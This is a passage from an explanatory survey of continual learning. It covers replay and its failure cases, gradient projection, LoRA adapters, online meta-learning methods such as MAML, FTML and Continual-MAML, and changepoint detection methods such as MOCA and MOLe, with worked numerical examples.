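*Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (Koh, Seo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that transfers previously learned knowledge on a schedule instead of at task boundaries, and uses the data to set how much weight the past gets relative to the present. The method was tested on streams in which classes come and go gradually, including a periodic version in which they return. It outperformed earlier methods by large margins on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two larger image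 collections.

Research on language models has also examined which old data to replay and whether they must be stored. *Replay on Demand* (2026) found that when a language model continues pre-training on new text, replaying a fixed mixture of old text reduces forgetting overall, but the sources the model forgot most without replay generally remain the ones it forgets most. The paper's method concentrates replay on those sources. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a small model on four tasks in turn (adding, reversing, sorting and modular addition) and eliminated forgetting without stored data by replaying examples the model had generated itself. But this method limits how far the model's predictions on old material can move during fine-tuning, so someone still has to mark where fine-tuning begins.

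### When replay increases forgetting

Replaying too few examples can cause more forgetting than replaying none. *Replay can provably increase forgetting* (Mahdaviyeh, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear regression with more weights than training examples. In its setup, the data contain no noise, one set of weights solves every task, and training moves the weights to the nearest solution of the current task.

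The argument uses three examples, x1, x2 and x3. x1 and x3 are at right angles, so training on one does not affect the error on the other, while x2 overlaps with both. If the learner learns x1 and x2 and then trains on x3, it disturbs what it learned about x2 but not x1. If it replays x2 while training on x3, it keeps what it learned about x2 but disturbs what it learned about x1.

Replay can increase forgetting, as a small example shows. Let x1 = (1, 0, 0), x2 = (1, 1, 1)/√3 and x3 = (0, 1, 0). Of ten tasks, the first nine all contain x1, one of those nine also contains x2, and the last contains only x3. After nine tasks the learner makes no error on x1 or x2, so the difference between its weights and the correct ones must be perpendicular to both, for instance (0, −1, 1). Training on x3 alone changes this difference to (0, 0, 1), which gives a squared error of 1/3 on x2 and none on x1.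 Replaying x2 while training on x3 changes it to (−½, 0, ½) instead, which gives no error on x2 but a squared error of 1/4 on x1. Because x1 appears in nine tasks, replay raises the total error from 1/3 to 9/4. As more tasks containing x1 are added before the last one, average forgetting without replay shrinks towards zero, while with replay it stays at 1/4.

This example depends on choosing the worst item to replay, but Mahdaviyeh and colleagues also proved that for some pairs of tasks, replaying randomly chosen examples increases forgetting on average. In their setting, replay does not increase forgetting when there would be none without it, or when the angle between the tasks, as they define it, is more than 45 degrees.

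Replay also sometimes increased forgetting in a neural network trained on two tasks from MNIST. When the network learned to tell 0 from 1 and then 6 from 7, replay always helped. When it learned to tell 0 from 6 and then 1 from 7, replaying two examples increased forgetting, and replay began to help only with four or more. The practical risk is therefore with very small buffers. In Buzzega and colleagues' experiments, with 200 or more stored images, replay consistently beat training without protection against forgetting.

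### Projecting the gradient

Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) uses stored examples to check each update instead of training on them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's original method compares the new gradient with a separate gradient for every earlier task, which becomes slow as tasks accumulate. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced these with a single gradient g_ref, computed on a random batch from the whole memory. If the new gradient g conflicts with it, meaning that g · g_ref is negative, the method removes the conflicting part:

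g̃ = g − (g · g_ref / g_ref · g_ref) g_ref

"Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM" tested A-GEM on sequences of 20 tasks with one pass over the data, using three tasks to tune settings and 17 to measure results. A-GEM matched the average accuracy of the original method, GEM, while running about 100 times faster and using about a tenth of the memory. EWC was only slightly better than no protection against forgetting, because it needs many passes and a large network to work well.

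When the angle φ between g and g_ref is more than 90 degrees, the projection slows the fall in the new task's loss to sin²φ times its normal rate. That is 75% of the normal rate at 120 degrees, 25% at 150 degrees, and zero at 180 degrees. In the one-weight model, the first step moves θ to 0.1 because the old task's gradient is zero at θ = 0. After that, the two gradients point in opposite directions, so the weight never moves again.

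A-GEM needs a boundary because it adds examples to its memory when a task ends. Buzzega and colleagues replaced this step with reservoir sampling, but their version scored only 28% to 29% on MNIST-360, far below plain replay. *Clustering-based Domain-Incremental Learning* (Lamers, Vidal and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that updates the memory after every batch. It assigns each new example to the nearest of a fixed number of clusters and drops the less informative members when a cluster is full. The clusters are meant to keep the memory varied, as equal shares per task would, without requiring task labels.

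### Adapters on pre-trained models

Many recent methods start from a large pre-trained network and change it only slightly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. In a standard vision transformer, a common image-recognition network, a 768 × 768 weight matrix has 589,824 entries, while B and A together have 6,144 for a correction of rank 4.

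Continual learning methods based on LoRA usually train a new pair of matrices for each task and freeze the earlier pairs. *Online-LoRA* (Wei, Li and Marculescu, 2024) instead uses plateaus in the loss, as Aljundi and colleagues' method does, to decide when to start a new pair. It merges the old pair into W so that storage does not grow. Training the new pair can still change the model's old answers, because the new pair is added to the same matrix. The method therefore also penalises changes to important LoRA weights, and updates its importance estimates as the data arrive. At rank 4, it needs these estimates for about 147,000 LoRA weights instead of the network's 86.6 million weights.

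Wei and colleagues report better results than earlier task-free methods on five image datasets, including CIFAR-100, both when new classes arrive and when the style of the images changes. Their method doesn't require known task boundaries, but they assume that the data stay stable long enough for the model to converge before each shift. They treat gradual change as a series of small abrupt shifts.

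Later LoRA methods have mostly focused instead on how to combine many adapters when the task isn't specified at test time. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) describes one approach that adds all the adapters together and another that learns a gate to set how much each contributes, although the gates can also suffer forgetting. These methods still train on a separate dataset for each task, as do those in *When One Adapter Speaks for Many* (2026) and *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025).

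Adapters can also slow learning after a change. *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (2026) analysed a simplified model that learns two tasks in sequence. It found that LoRA reduces interference with a first task that was not fully learned, but that its starting values delay learning of the second. LoRA trains two matrices, A and B. B usually starts at zero, which makes the gradient for A zero as well, so at first only B can change. Raising the rank helped only until it matched the complexity of the new task, while forgetting kept growing.

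### One model for everything seen so far

All these methods aim for a single model of old and new data, but they represent the old data differently, as a penalty, a set of uncertainties, a buffer or a constraint on the gradient. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that when a model that mixes an old and a new skill trains only on new data, the best setting gives the old skill a weight of zero, even though the model could represent both. Replay prevents this only by adding old data to the training distribution, which changes the optimum. Longer training therefore does not make a model trained with replay match one that only has to keep up with the latest data.

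These methods often favor earlier data more strongly as the stream gets longer. In Bayesian Gradient Descent, uncertainty about the weights shrinks, so they change less, and in reservoir replay, each new example is less likely to be stored in the buffer. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) gives theoretical support for this approach, reaching the best possible rate of forgetting by strengthening the penalty as the sequence goes on. At the extreme, *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) points out, a learner that never changes its state can never forget.

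How much protecting old tasks slows the learning of new ones depends on how much the tasks conflict. In the A-GEM experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues measured accuracy over the first ten batches of each new task and found little difference between methods. Protection barely slowed new learning, but it didn't speed it up either, and they concluded that the methods transfer little knowledge even when they eliminate forgetting.

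Preventing forgetting can speed up learning when old and new data serve the same goal. Aljundi and colleagues trained a small robot to avoid obstacles in an arena. After several collisions on its left, recent data taught it only to turn right, and it could forget how to avoid obstacles on its right. With a penalty to reduce forgetting, its collisions fell faster.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that replay had a similar benefit in language models trained with reinforcement learning, where the model tries problems and trains on the attempts that succeed. Under standard training, the model became more likely to solve a problem on a single try, but the share of problems it could solve at least once in 128 tries fell substantially. This matters because the model can't learn from a problem it never solves. Replay brought back some of the lost solutions, and the model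 kept improving after standard training had levelled off.

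## How do methods built for fast adaptation work?

Methods built for fast adaptation look for starting weights from which a few updates lead to good performance on whatever task comes next, whereas the methods in the last section look for one setting of the weights that suits all the data so far. A music app built for fast adaptation might predict a new listener's first responses badly, but it would adapt to her after a handful of songs.

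### Learning a starting point

Meta-learning means training a model so that it learns new tasks from little data. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced its best-known algorithm, usually called MAML. It trains on many tasks in two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model starts from weights θ and takes a gradient step on a few examples of task i:

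φ_i = θ − η ∇L_i(θ)

The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights φ_i on other examples of the same task. It then moves θ in the direction that lowers this loss, added up over a batch of tasks:

θ ← θ − β ∇_θ Σ L_i(φ_i)

Here η and β are step sizes. The fast weights φ_i each adapt to a single task, and the slow weights θ accumulate what is common to all the tasks.

A model with one weight shows how the starting point differs from the result of ordinary training. Suppose task A has the loss ½θ², with its minimum at 0, and task B has the loss 2(θ − 1)², with its minimum at 1. Ordinary training on both tasks together settles at θ = 0.8, closer to B's minimum because B's loss curves four times as sharply.

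Now run one round of MAML from 0.8, with η = 0.2 and β = 0.5. The inner step on A moves the weight to 0.64, and the inner step on B moves it to 0.96. B has almost arrived and A has not. For the outer step, we need to know how each adapted loss responds to the starting point:

- At 0.64, the gradient of A's loss is 0.64. Moving the starting point by one unit moves A's adapted weight by 0.8, so A contributes 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.512.
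- At 0.96, the gradient of B's loss is −0.16. Moving the starting point by one unit moves B's adapted weight by only 0.2, so B contributes 0.2 × (−0.16) = −0.032.

The sum is 0.48, so θ moves from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.56. Further rounds bring it to 0.2.

| Starting point | Average loss before adapting | Weight after one step on A | Weight after one step on B | Average loss after one step |
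|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (ordinary training) | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.104 |
| 0.2 (MAML) | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.032 |

One gradient step removes 80% of the error on task B but only 20% of the error on task A, so MAML starts near the solution to A. Its loss is more than three times that of joint training before adaptation, but less than a third of it after one step. A test without adaptation would therefore favor joint training, which is the wrong choice for a model that will be allowed to adapt.

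The factors 0.8 and 0.2 in the outer step come from differentiating through the inner step, which requires second derivatives of the loss. First-order MAML leaves out these derivatives. In the example it settles at 0.5, with an average loss of 0.05 after one step. In Finn and colleagues' tests on real networks, the shortcut barely reduced accuracy. On MiniImagenet, a set of photographs, the model had to tell apart five classes it had never seen, after one labelled image of each. Full MAML reached 48.7% and the first-order version 48.1%, with about 33% faster network computation. A network trained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the five images reached 28.9%. With five images per class, MAML's lead over that baseline shrank from 20 points to 13.

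"Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks" also trained a small network on sine waves, where each task was a wave with its own height and horizontal shift. After MAML training, the network could fit a new wave from five points. Even when all the points came from one half of the input range, it predicted the wave correctly in the other half, so its starting weights must have captured that the waves repeat. A network trained on all the waves together could not do this, because different waves give contradictory outputs for the same input.

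MAML relies on the experimenter to group training examples by task and to keep all the training tasks available for sampling at any time. A stream provides neither the grouping nor the access to all tasks.

### Tasks that arrive one at a time

Finn, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Online Meta-Learning*, moved MAML into a setting where tasks arrive in rounds. In round t the learner commits to a starting point θ_t, a task arrives, and the learner adapts with some update procedure U_t, such as a gradient step. Only the loss after adapting counts, so the regret is

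Σ L_t(U_t(θ_t)) − min_θ Σ L_t(U_t(θ))

The comparator is the best single starting point in hindsight, which can then be adapted to each task. It is harder to match than the fixed model in static regret, but easier to match than the freely changing model in dynamic regret.

Follow the meta leader (FTML) always picks the starting point that would have worked best on the tasks so far. If the losses are smooth and strongly convex and the inner step is small, its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Neural networks don't meet these conditions, so the evidence that FTML works for them comes from experiments.

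One of these, Rainbow MNIST, contains 56 tasks that combine seven background colours, two sizes and four rotations of the digits, with 900 images per task. FTML needed fewer images to reach 90% accuracy as the stream went on. In another stream of 90 tasks, the network had to estimate the position and angle of an object on a table, and FTML solved many of the tasks from 10 examples. A network that trained on all past tasks in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the new one did no better than a network that skipped the fine-tuning, which suggests that fine-tuning on little data can overfit when the starting point was not trained for it. On CIFAR-100, FTML learned faster, but networks trained from scratch reached about the same accuracy after 2,000 examples of a task.

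The published FTML algorithm needs marked task boundaries, although *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) describes it as working on a stream without them. It starts a new dataset for each task, adapts from θ using only that dataset, and returns to θ when the next task begins. It avoids forgetting by storing every example it has seen.

Without task boundaries, the learner needs a rule for when to return to its slow weights. Researchers have tried returning at every step, never returning, and returning when the loss jumps.

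### Going back at every step

He et al. argued that no single model can fit tasks with conflicting labels, so they split the learner into two functions. The What function turns the last k labelled examples into a description of the current task. The How function turns that description into a model, which predicts the next labels. MAML fits this scheme if the What function takes a few gradient steps from the starting weights θ on the last k examples and the adapted weights serve as the description. Because the learner infers the task again at every step, it doesn't need to know when the task changes. But just after a switch, its examples still come from the old task, so it gets its first batch of predictions wrong.

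The slow weights can also forget, because they are trained on one task at a time. He and colleagues therefore update them with Bayesian Gradient Descent, which changes uncertain weights faster than certain ones, and call the combination MetaBGD. In the variant MetaCoG, the inner loop changes only a mask that scales each weight by a factor between 0 and 1. In another variant, MetaELLA, it changes only ten coefficients that mix ten stored sets of weights.

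In one experiment, the network learned five versions of MNIST, each of which shuffled the ten labels differently. The images alone don't show which version applies. After training on all five, each learner took five gradient steps on a cue of 128 labelled images from one version. The three meta-learners regained accuracy on the earlier versions. Bayesian Gradient Descent applied directly to the network, and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, did no better than chance on those versions after the same five steps.

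The cue contains about 13 images per class, so the network recovered in a few steps, but not from especially few examples. He et al. also tested only versions that the network had trained on. A network that could learn any shuffling of the labels within five steps would have scored just as well, so the result does not distinguish remembering an old task from quickly learning a new one.

A third experiment used 20 characters from each of 10 alphabets in Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, with a single output layer for all 200. Here the images do reveal the task. The meta-learners did about as well as Bayesian Gradient Descent with a separate output layer for each alphabet, a setup that requires knowing the task. With a single output layer, Bayesian Gradient Descent scored zero on every alphabet but the last.

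### Never going back

If tasks change gradually, going back to the slow weights throws away useful adaptation, because yesterday's fast weights are probably close to what today needs. Rajasegaran, Finn and Levine (2022), in *Fully Online Meta-Learning Without Task Boundaries*, keep the fast weights running for the whole stream and use the slow weights only as an anchor. After every ten new examples, the fast weights change by

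φ ← φ − η [∇L_new(φ) + λ(φ − θ)]

The second term has the same form as the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, but it treats every weight as equally important and its anchor θ is learned. To update θ, the algorithm draws a random batch from a buffer of all past data, measures the loss of φ on it, and differentiates back through the last few fast updates to find how θ should change to lower that loss. Because the penalty always pulls φ toward θ, adaptation is complete only if θ itself moves to values that suit the new task.

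The outer loop here optimizes performance on all past data, as methods for preventing forgetting aim to do. This can help adaptation only if one function fits the old and new tasks reasonably well, an assumption that Rajasegaran and colleagues state. Their main stream had 1,200 tasks drawn from CIFAR-100. Each task used five classes, three new and two kept from the previous task, and the network had to predict whether two images showed the same class. This question is the same in every task, so the tasks cannot conflict in the way the shuffled MNIST labels do.

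The method's error rate on this stream fell from 50% to about 15%, lower than FTML's, even though FTML was given the task boundaries. On Rainbow MNIST, its error rate fell to about 10% after fewer than 20 tasks, again lower than FTML's. Without the outer updates, it hardly improved from task to task. These error rates were measured on held-out images after the network had adapted to each task, so they show how much earlier tasks helped but not how many mistakes the network made while adapting. Like FTML, the method stores the whole stream.

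### Going back when the loss jumps

*Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* introduced a method that decides from the data when to go back. Continual-MAML first trains its slow weights, and the size of its inner step, with ordinary MAML on a fixed dataset. In the stream it works as follows:

1. The system predicts the labels of a new batch with its current fast weights, then receives the right labels.
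2. It makes a trial set of fast weights by taking a gradient step from the slow weights on the new batch.
3. If the current fast weights have a loss nearly as low as the trial ones, the system assumes that the task has not changed and goes on fine-tuning the current ones.
4. If their loss is higher by more than a set margin, it assumes a switch. It updates the slow weights using the data it collected from the finished task, and then starts again from the slow weights on the new batch.

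The update to the slow weights depends on how surprising the finished task was. If the adapted model still had a high loss on it, the task was probably unfamiliar and the update is nearly full-sized. If the loss was low, the slow weights barely change. The comparison favors the trial weights because they have already trained on the batch used to test them, so the margin has to be large enough to allow for this.

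### The OSAKA experiments

Caccia and colleagues also built a test for such methods, the OSAKA scenario. At each step the hidden context stays the same with probability α and otherwise switches, so a task lasts 1/(1 − α) steps on average, which is 50 steps at α = 0.98 and 10 steps at α = 0.90. The stream with α = 0.98 is labeled the less steady one in one results caption, but it is the steadier one by the paper's own definition. Some tasks come from the pre-training data and others from data new to the model. Methods are scored by cumulative online accuracy.

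The experiments used three streams:

- In the Omniglot stream, the model pre-trained on 1,000 handwritten characters. The stream mixed Omniglot characters with MNIST digits and small pictures of clothing, in tasks with ten classes and one image of each.
- In the Synbols stream, the model pre-trained on computer-generated images of the characters of one alphabet. The stream added a second alphabet and a task in which the model had to name the font of a character from the first. Each task had four classes and four images of each.
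- In the Tiered-ImageNet stream, the model pre-trained on photographs from some broad categories. The stream added photographs from two further groups of categories, one of them chosen to be unlike the pre-training data.

The first two streams lasted 10,000 steps and the third 20,000. Caccia and colleagues chose each method's settings by random search, with the same number of trials for each. They then ran every method 20 times on new streams. In the table, "MAML" adapts its fast weights but never changes its slow weights after pre-training. "Basic Continual-MAML" has no pre-training, updates its slow weights at full strength, and recomputes its fast weights at every step.

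| Method | Synbols, α = 0.98 | Synbols, α = 0.90 | Tiered-ImageNet, α = 0.98 | Tiered-ImageNet, α = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Adam | 59.6% | 27.5% | 44.5% | 22.7% |
| Bayesian Gradient Descent | 68.3% | 33.9% | 54.8% | 27.7% |
| MAML | 71.2% | 69.3% | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| MetaBGD | 72.5% | 60.3% | 55.9% | 46.8% |
| Basic Continual-MAML | 74.4% | 61.2% | 61.4% | 53.7% |
| Full Continual-MAML | 86.3% | 76.3% | 69.1% | 53.4% |

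Online Adam keeps a single set of weights and updates it on every batch, so it has no starting point made for adaptation. It has time to relearn each task when tasks last 50 steps, but when they last ten, it scores 27.5% on Synbols, where guessing gives 25%. MAML, which learns such a starting point, scores only two points lower with ten-step tasks than with 50-step tasks.

MAML does poorly on tasks unlike its pre-training data. On Synbols at α = 0.98, it scored 90.3% on the alphabet it was pre-trained on but only 37.9% on identifying fonts, where full Continual-MAML reached 72.0%. The font task uses images similar to those in pre-training, but the features that distinguish letters are of little use for distinguishing fonts, and one inner step can't learn new ones. Continual-MAML learns them gradually by updating its slow weights.

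Every method makes some unavoidable errors, because no learner can foresee a switch. On Synbols at α = 0.90, a learner that guessed on the first batch after each switch and got everything else right would score 92.5%. Full Continual-MAML scored 76.3%, so most of its errors came from slow or incomplete adaptation.

On Tiered-ImageNet at α = 0.90, MAML beat full Continual-MAML by seven points. The paper's reply to reviewers attributes this to Continual-MAML's need to detect task switches correctly to avoid mixing gradients from different tasks, which is hard when the new tasks resemble the pre-training ones. The other results fit this explanation. A version that kept the loss-dependent updates but returned to the slow weights at every step scored 59.7% and varied little between runs. Continuing to fine-tune until a detected switch lowered the score to 53.4%, with a standard deviation of 6.4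 points. When tasks are short and similar, a learner can do best by keeping its slow weights frozen and adapting from them each time.

These streams mostly return to a source of tasks, such as an alphabet, from which the experimenters draw a few classes at a time, so the scores depend much more on learning a new set of classes quickly than on recalling a particular old set. Caccia and colleagues also tuned every method on streams of the same kind as the test streams, whereas a deployed learner sees its stream only once and has no practice run in which to choose a margin.

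### Does protection against forgetting slow adaptation?

MetaBGD and basic Continual-MAML differ mainly in that MetaBGD protects its slow weights with Bayesian Gradient Descent. Dropping that protection raised accuracy by 0.9 to 7.8 points in five of the six experiments, though the smallest gain, on Synbols at α = 0.90, is well within the spread between runs. In the sixth, the Omniglot stream at α = 0.98, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 89.5%. Dropping the protection also cut computation by 80%.

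This is decent evidence that one kind of protection against forgetting hurts more than it helps when methods are scored on their errors throughout the stream. It is much weaker evidence that forgetting doesn't matter.

Bayesian Gradient Descent is a fairly crude way to protect against forgetting, and it takes a lot of compute. It draws five random versions of the weights for every update, which makes training take about five times as much compute, so removing it saves 80%. Removing a simple penalty or a small replay buffer would not have saved as much. The experiments did not include any replay methods.

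The tasks were also very easy to relearn. One batch of 10 or 16 images represented the whole task fairly well, and the networks had four layers. Memory prevents errors in proportion to how much harder it is to relearn a task than to recall it, and the experimental design kept that difference small. The results don't show what would happen with a task that takes thousands of examples to relearn.

Full Continual-MAML also has mild protection against forgetting. The size of its slow-weight updates depends on the loss, so the slow weights barely move when a task is familiar. Caccia and colleagues say that without this, the slow weights overfit to the current task and interfere with earlier knowledge. Adding these loss-dependent updates to pre-trained Continual-MAML raised its score on Tiered-ImageNet at α = 0.98 from 59.1% to 66.7%, but lowered its score on Synbols from 78.4% to 74.8%.

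### From small image models to language models

Work in 2025 and 2026 has carried the two loops into language models. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a language model go on training while it reads. Most language models use attention, which looks back over all the earlier text and so becomes slower as the text grows. Their model looks back over only the last 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) and stores older text in its weights, by taking a gradient step on its own prediction errors after every 1,000 tokens. An outer loop trains the starting weights W_0 to minimise

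(1/T) Σ ℓ_t(W_(t−1))

This objective, written here for an update after each token, is the stream loss from earlier divided by the number of tokens. MAML scores the model after it has adapted, while this objective counts every prediction along the way. In a small test, updating while reading helped little when the starting weights came from ordinary training, but a model with meta-learned starting weights did almost as well as one with full attention.

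Tandon and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scaled as well as full attention on texts up to 128,000 tokens, and ran 2.7 times faster at that length. To limit forgetting, the model updates only the last quarter of its blocks while reading, and each of those blocks keeps a second, frozen layer to preserve knowledge from pre-training. It starts each new text from W_0, so what it learns from one text does not carry over to the next.

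Other researchers build the fast weights into the network's architecture, so that a fixed rule updates them as each token arrives. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) links such models to meta-learning because their memory changes continually without reference to any task. It uses reinforcement learning to train them to predict longer stretches of text than the next token. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) tested several designs in models with about 130 million parameters and found improvements on controlled arithmetic tests, but "not a uniform win" in general language ability.

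Fast weights can be text instead of numbers. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's parameters as the slow weights and its prompts as the fast ones. The method alternates between six steps of reinforcement learning on the parameters and a round of prompt rewriting, in which a second language model criticises the first one's attempts and proposes better instructions. In one run, the task changed every 200 steps, from checking facts to predicting a program's output to answering physics questions. On the program task, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, while the combined method finished at 39.8%.

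Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which absorb task-specific information so that the parameters need to change less. In a separate test, a model that had trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone fell to about 0% on fact checking within 40 steps of new training, while one that had trained with both kinds of weight learned the new task about as well as the original model. The prompts change on a fixed schedule, so the method needs no boundary signal. But each rewrite of the prompts uses the problems from the next six steps, which a learner that sees each item only once could not see in advance. Each of the three tasks also appeared only once, so the run tested adaptation but not recall.

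MAML is still used where data come divided into tasks. *TMAML* (2026) applies the first-order version to forecasting time series that have little history, and *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) uses the one-step version to study the weights that meta-learning produces. *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models via Low-Rank Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning* (2025) makes the two loops practical for large models by training only low-rank matrices like those in LoRA. At test time it adapts a copy of the weights to each new task, then deletes the copy and reloads the originals.

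*From Trajectories to Instructions* (2026) replaces the inner loop with a single gradient-free step computed from a written instruction. It reports results as good as or better than the baselines in a simulated grid world, with much shorter training time per iteration. However, the method speeds up adaptation by using an instruction that tells the model which task it faces, and task-free learners don't get that information.

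Knowing when the task changes is of limited use if a system can't tell which task comes next. *CoMetaPNS* (2026) studies models that learn to simulate individual patients' hearts from a stream of data in which the patient changes from time to time. A system that can identify when the patient changes, but not who the new patient is, can treat every change as a new task. It then counts a returning patient as several different tasks, retrains on a patient it has already learned, and forms an increasingly distorted estimate of how patients vary.

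## How can a learner tell that the task has changed or returned?

The music app that had stored both sets of answers needed two songs to identify the listener's mood. It has to detect that her responses no longer fit the mood it had assumed, then pick the stored mood that does. Statisticians have studied change detection since the 1950s, and the mathematics for abrupt changes is well understood, but recognising which old task has returned is harder.

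### A belief about how long the task has lasted

In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) track the run length, the number of items since the last change. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and a separate model for each, trained only on the items in that run. To predict the next item, it averages the models' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

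Each new item raises the probability of run lengths whose models predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. The algorithm also allows for a change at every step. The hazard is the probability of a change given how long the run has lasted. If changes are equally likely at any moment, the hazard is 1 divided by the average run length.

Suppose the listener's mood may change before each song with probability 0.02, so that a mood lasts 50 songs on average. The app is sure that she is cheerful, and then she skips a song she would normally play. The model of her cheerful mood gave this skip a probability of 0.01. A fresh model, which knows only how moods generally work, gives it 0.2. The two explanations compare as follows:

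her mood changed: 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004

her mood did not change: 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098

The app calculates the probability of a change as 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0098) = 0.29. The skip was 20 times as likely after a change as without one, but changes are so rare that she is still probably cheerful.

Then she skips a second song of the same kind. The new model has already learned from one skip, so it gives this skip a probability of 0.4. The app must also allow for the possibility that her mood changed only just now.

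| Explanation | Belief before the second song | Probability of the skip | Product | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still the old mood | 0.98 × 0.71 = 0.696 | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.06 |
| Changed at the first skip | 0.98 × 0.29 = 0.284 | 0.4 | 0.1136 | 0.91 |
| Changed at the second skip | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0040 | 0.03 |

The estimated probability of a change is now 0.94. If she had played the second song instead of skipping it, the estimate would have dropped to 0.09, and the app would have treated the earlier skip as a one-off. This assumes that playing the song had a probability of 0.5 under the cheerful model, 0.1 under the newly begun model and 0.2 under a fresh one.

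The number of possible run lengths grows with the stream. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ones once their total probability is below about one in 10,000, which keeps the average computation per item on the order of the average run length. They ran the algorithm on measurements from a well during drilling, on stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and on the dates of coal mining explosions. In the drilling data, the moments when the run length fell to zero matched the visible jumps well.

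### Training through the detector

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the fresh model. If it had given the first skip a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.2, the belief in a change would have risen only to 0.04. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks*, by Harrison, Sharma and colleagues (2019), uses meta-learning to train the fresh model on a stream without marked boundaries. They call the method MOCA, for meta-learning via online changepoint analysis.

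MOCA keeps one adapted version of the model for every possible run length and weights their predictions by its current belief about the run length. After each label, it updates the belief, then adapts every version to the new item. Because the belief is a set of weights rather than a yes-or-no decision, it changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Training can therefore run the procedure on about 100 consecutive items, sum the prediction losses, and backpropagate through the belief updates to the starting parameters. This teaches the model both to adapt quickly and to tell tasks apart.

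Harrison and colleagues compared MOCA with versions of the same meta-learners that always adapted to the last 5, 10 or 50 items. Where the true times of the changes were known, they also compared MOCA with an oracle that was given those times.

- On sine waves whose height and shift changed at random, MOCA usually noticed a change after one point. It came close to the oracle and beat every fixed window, however often the waves changed. It missed a change when the first new point also happened to fit the old wave.
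- On Rainbow MNIST, it came close to the oracle when changes were rare. About six changes in seven also change the colour, so MOCA can often detect the change from the image before it has to name the digit.
- On photographs from miniImageNet, it beat every fixed window, but telling it the boundaries at test time improved its score by a large margin at every rate of change.
- In a decision problem where the reward depended on a hidden radius, only some situations revealed that the radius had changed. MOCA did better than the windows when changes were rare and about the same when they were frequent.
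- On eight-second tracks of basketball players' movements, it predicted the next step better than the windows and better than a recurrent network that could use the whole past.

Marking the boundaries during training helped little on the sine waves. In one test, Harrison and colleagues trained one model with MOCA and another with marked boundaries, then gave both models the boundaries at test time. The MOCA model did better. They think this is because MOCA always leaves some probability on the fresh model, which prevents the huge losses that can destabilise early training. Giving the fresh model a weight as small as 10⁻¹⁶ in the other model's loss closed the gap. In another test, marking a growing share of the changes made almost no difference during training but steadily helped at test time.

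MOCA's updates are fast enough for many live streams. One step took about 7 milliseconds after 25,000 items, without dropping any run lengths. But like Adams and MacKay's algorithm, MOCA treats every new task as a fresh draw, so it has to relearn a task that returns. Harrison and colleagues leave returning tasks to future work.

### Recognising a task that has returned

A mixture model handles returning tasks by keeping a separate component for each task it thinks it has met. Nagabandi, Finn and Levine (2018), in *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning*, do this with a method called MOLe. Each component is a complete set of network weights. When an item arrives, the probability that it belongs to a component is proportional to

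(probability of the item under the component) × (number of items the component has explained so far)

A possible new component gets a small constant α in place of the count. This rule is called the Chinese restaurant process because it resembles customers who tend to join busier tables but sometimes start a new one.

Suppose the app has assigned 300 songs to its cheerful component and 100 to its tired one, and α is 1. The listener's next response has a probability of 0.01 under the cheerful component, 0.5 under the tired one and 0.05 under a new one. Multiplying these by 300, 100 and α gives 3, 50 and 0.05, so the app gives the tired component a 94% probability after a single song. If the response had a probability of 0.0001 under both old components, the products would be 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05, and a new component would be the most likely, at 56%.

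The count covers the whole stream, so the rule does not account for the fact that the most recent task is probably still the current one. Adams and MacKay's hazard takes this into account.

MOLe updates every component with a gradient step scaled by that component's probability. New components start from weights trained with MAML. MOLe adapts a possible new component to nearby data and scores it on other data, which avoids the unfair advantage that Continual-MAML's loss-jump rule has to offset with a margin.

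Nagabandi and colleagues tested MOLe on simulated robots whose models predict the effect of each movement. A six-legged robot alternated between normal walking and walking with crippled legs every 500 steps, without a signal. MOLe created a component for each condition and returned to the right one, and the robot walked better each time a condition came back. With a model that simply kept training, the robot got worse at normal walking on its second and third attempts. In a longer trial that also included turns, this model started within 10% of MOLe at walking straight but was far behind when the robot walked straight again at the end.

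When a two-legged robot crossed slopes steeper than any in its training, MOLe used only one component, although a person would probably have labelled uphill and downhill as separate tasks. The model that kept training did about as well, which suggests that the slopes had enough in common for one set of weights to adapt to them.

### Choosing an expert without labels

Labels make it easier to recognize that a task has changed or returned, because the learner can check which component predicted the last label. A standard final test gives no labels, so the learner has to choose a component from the input alone.

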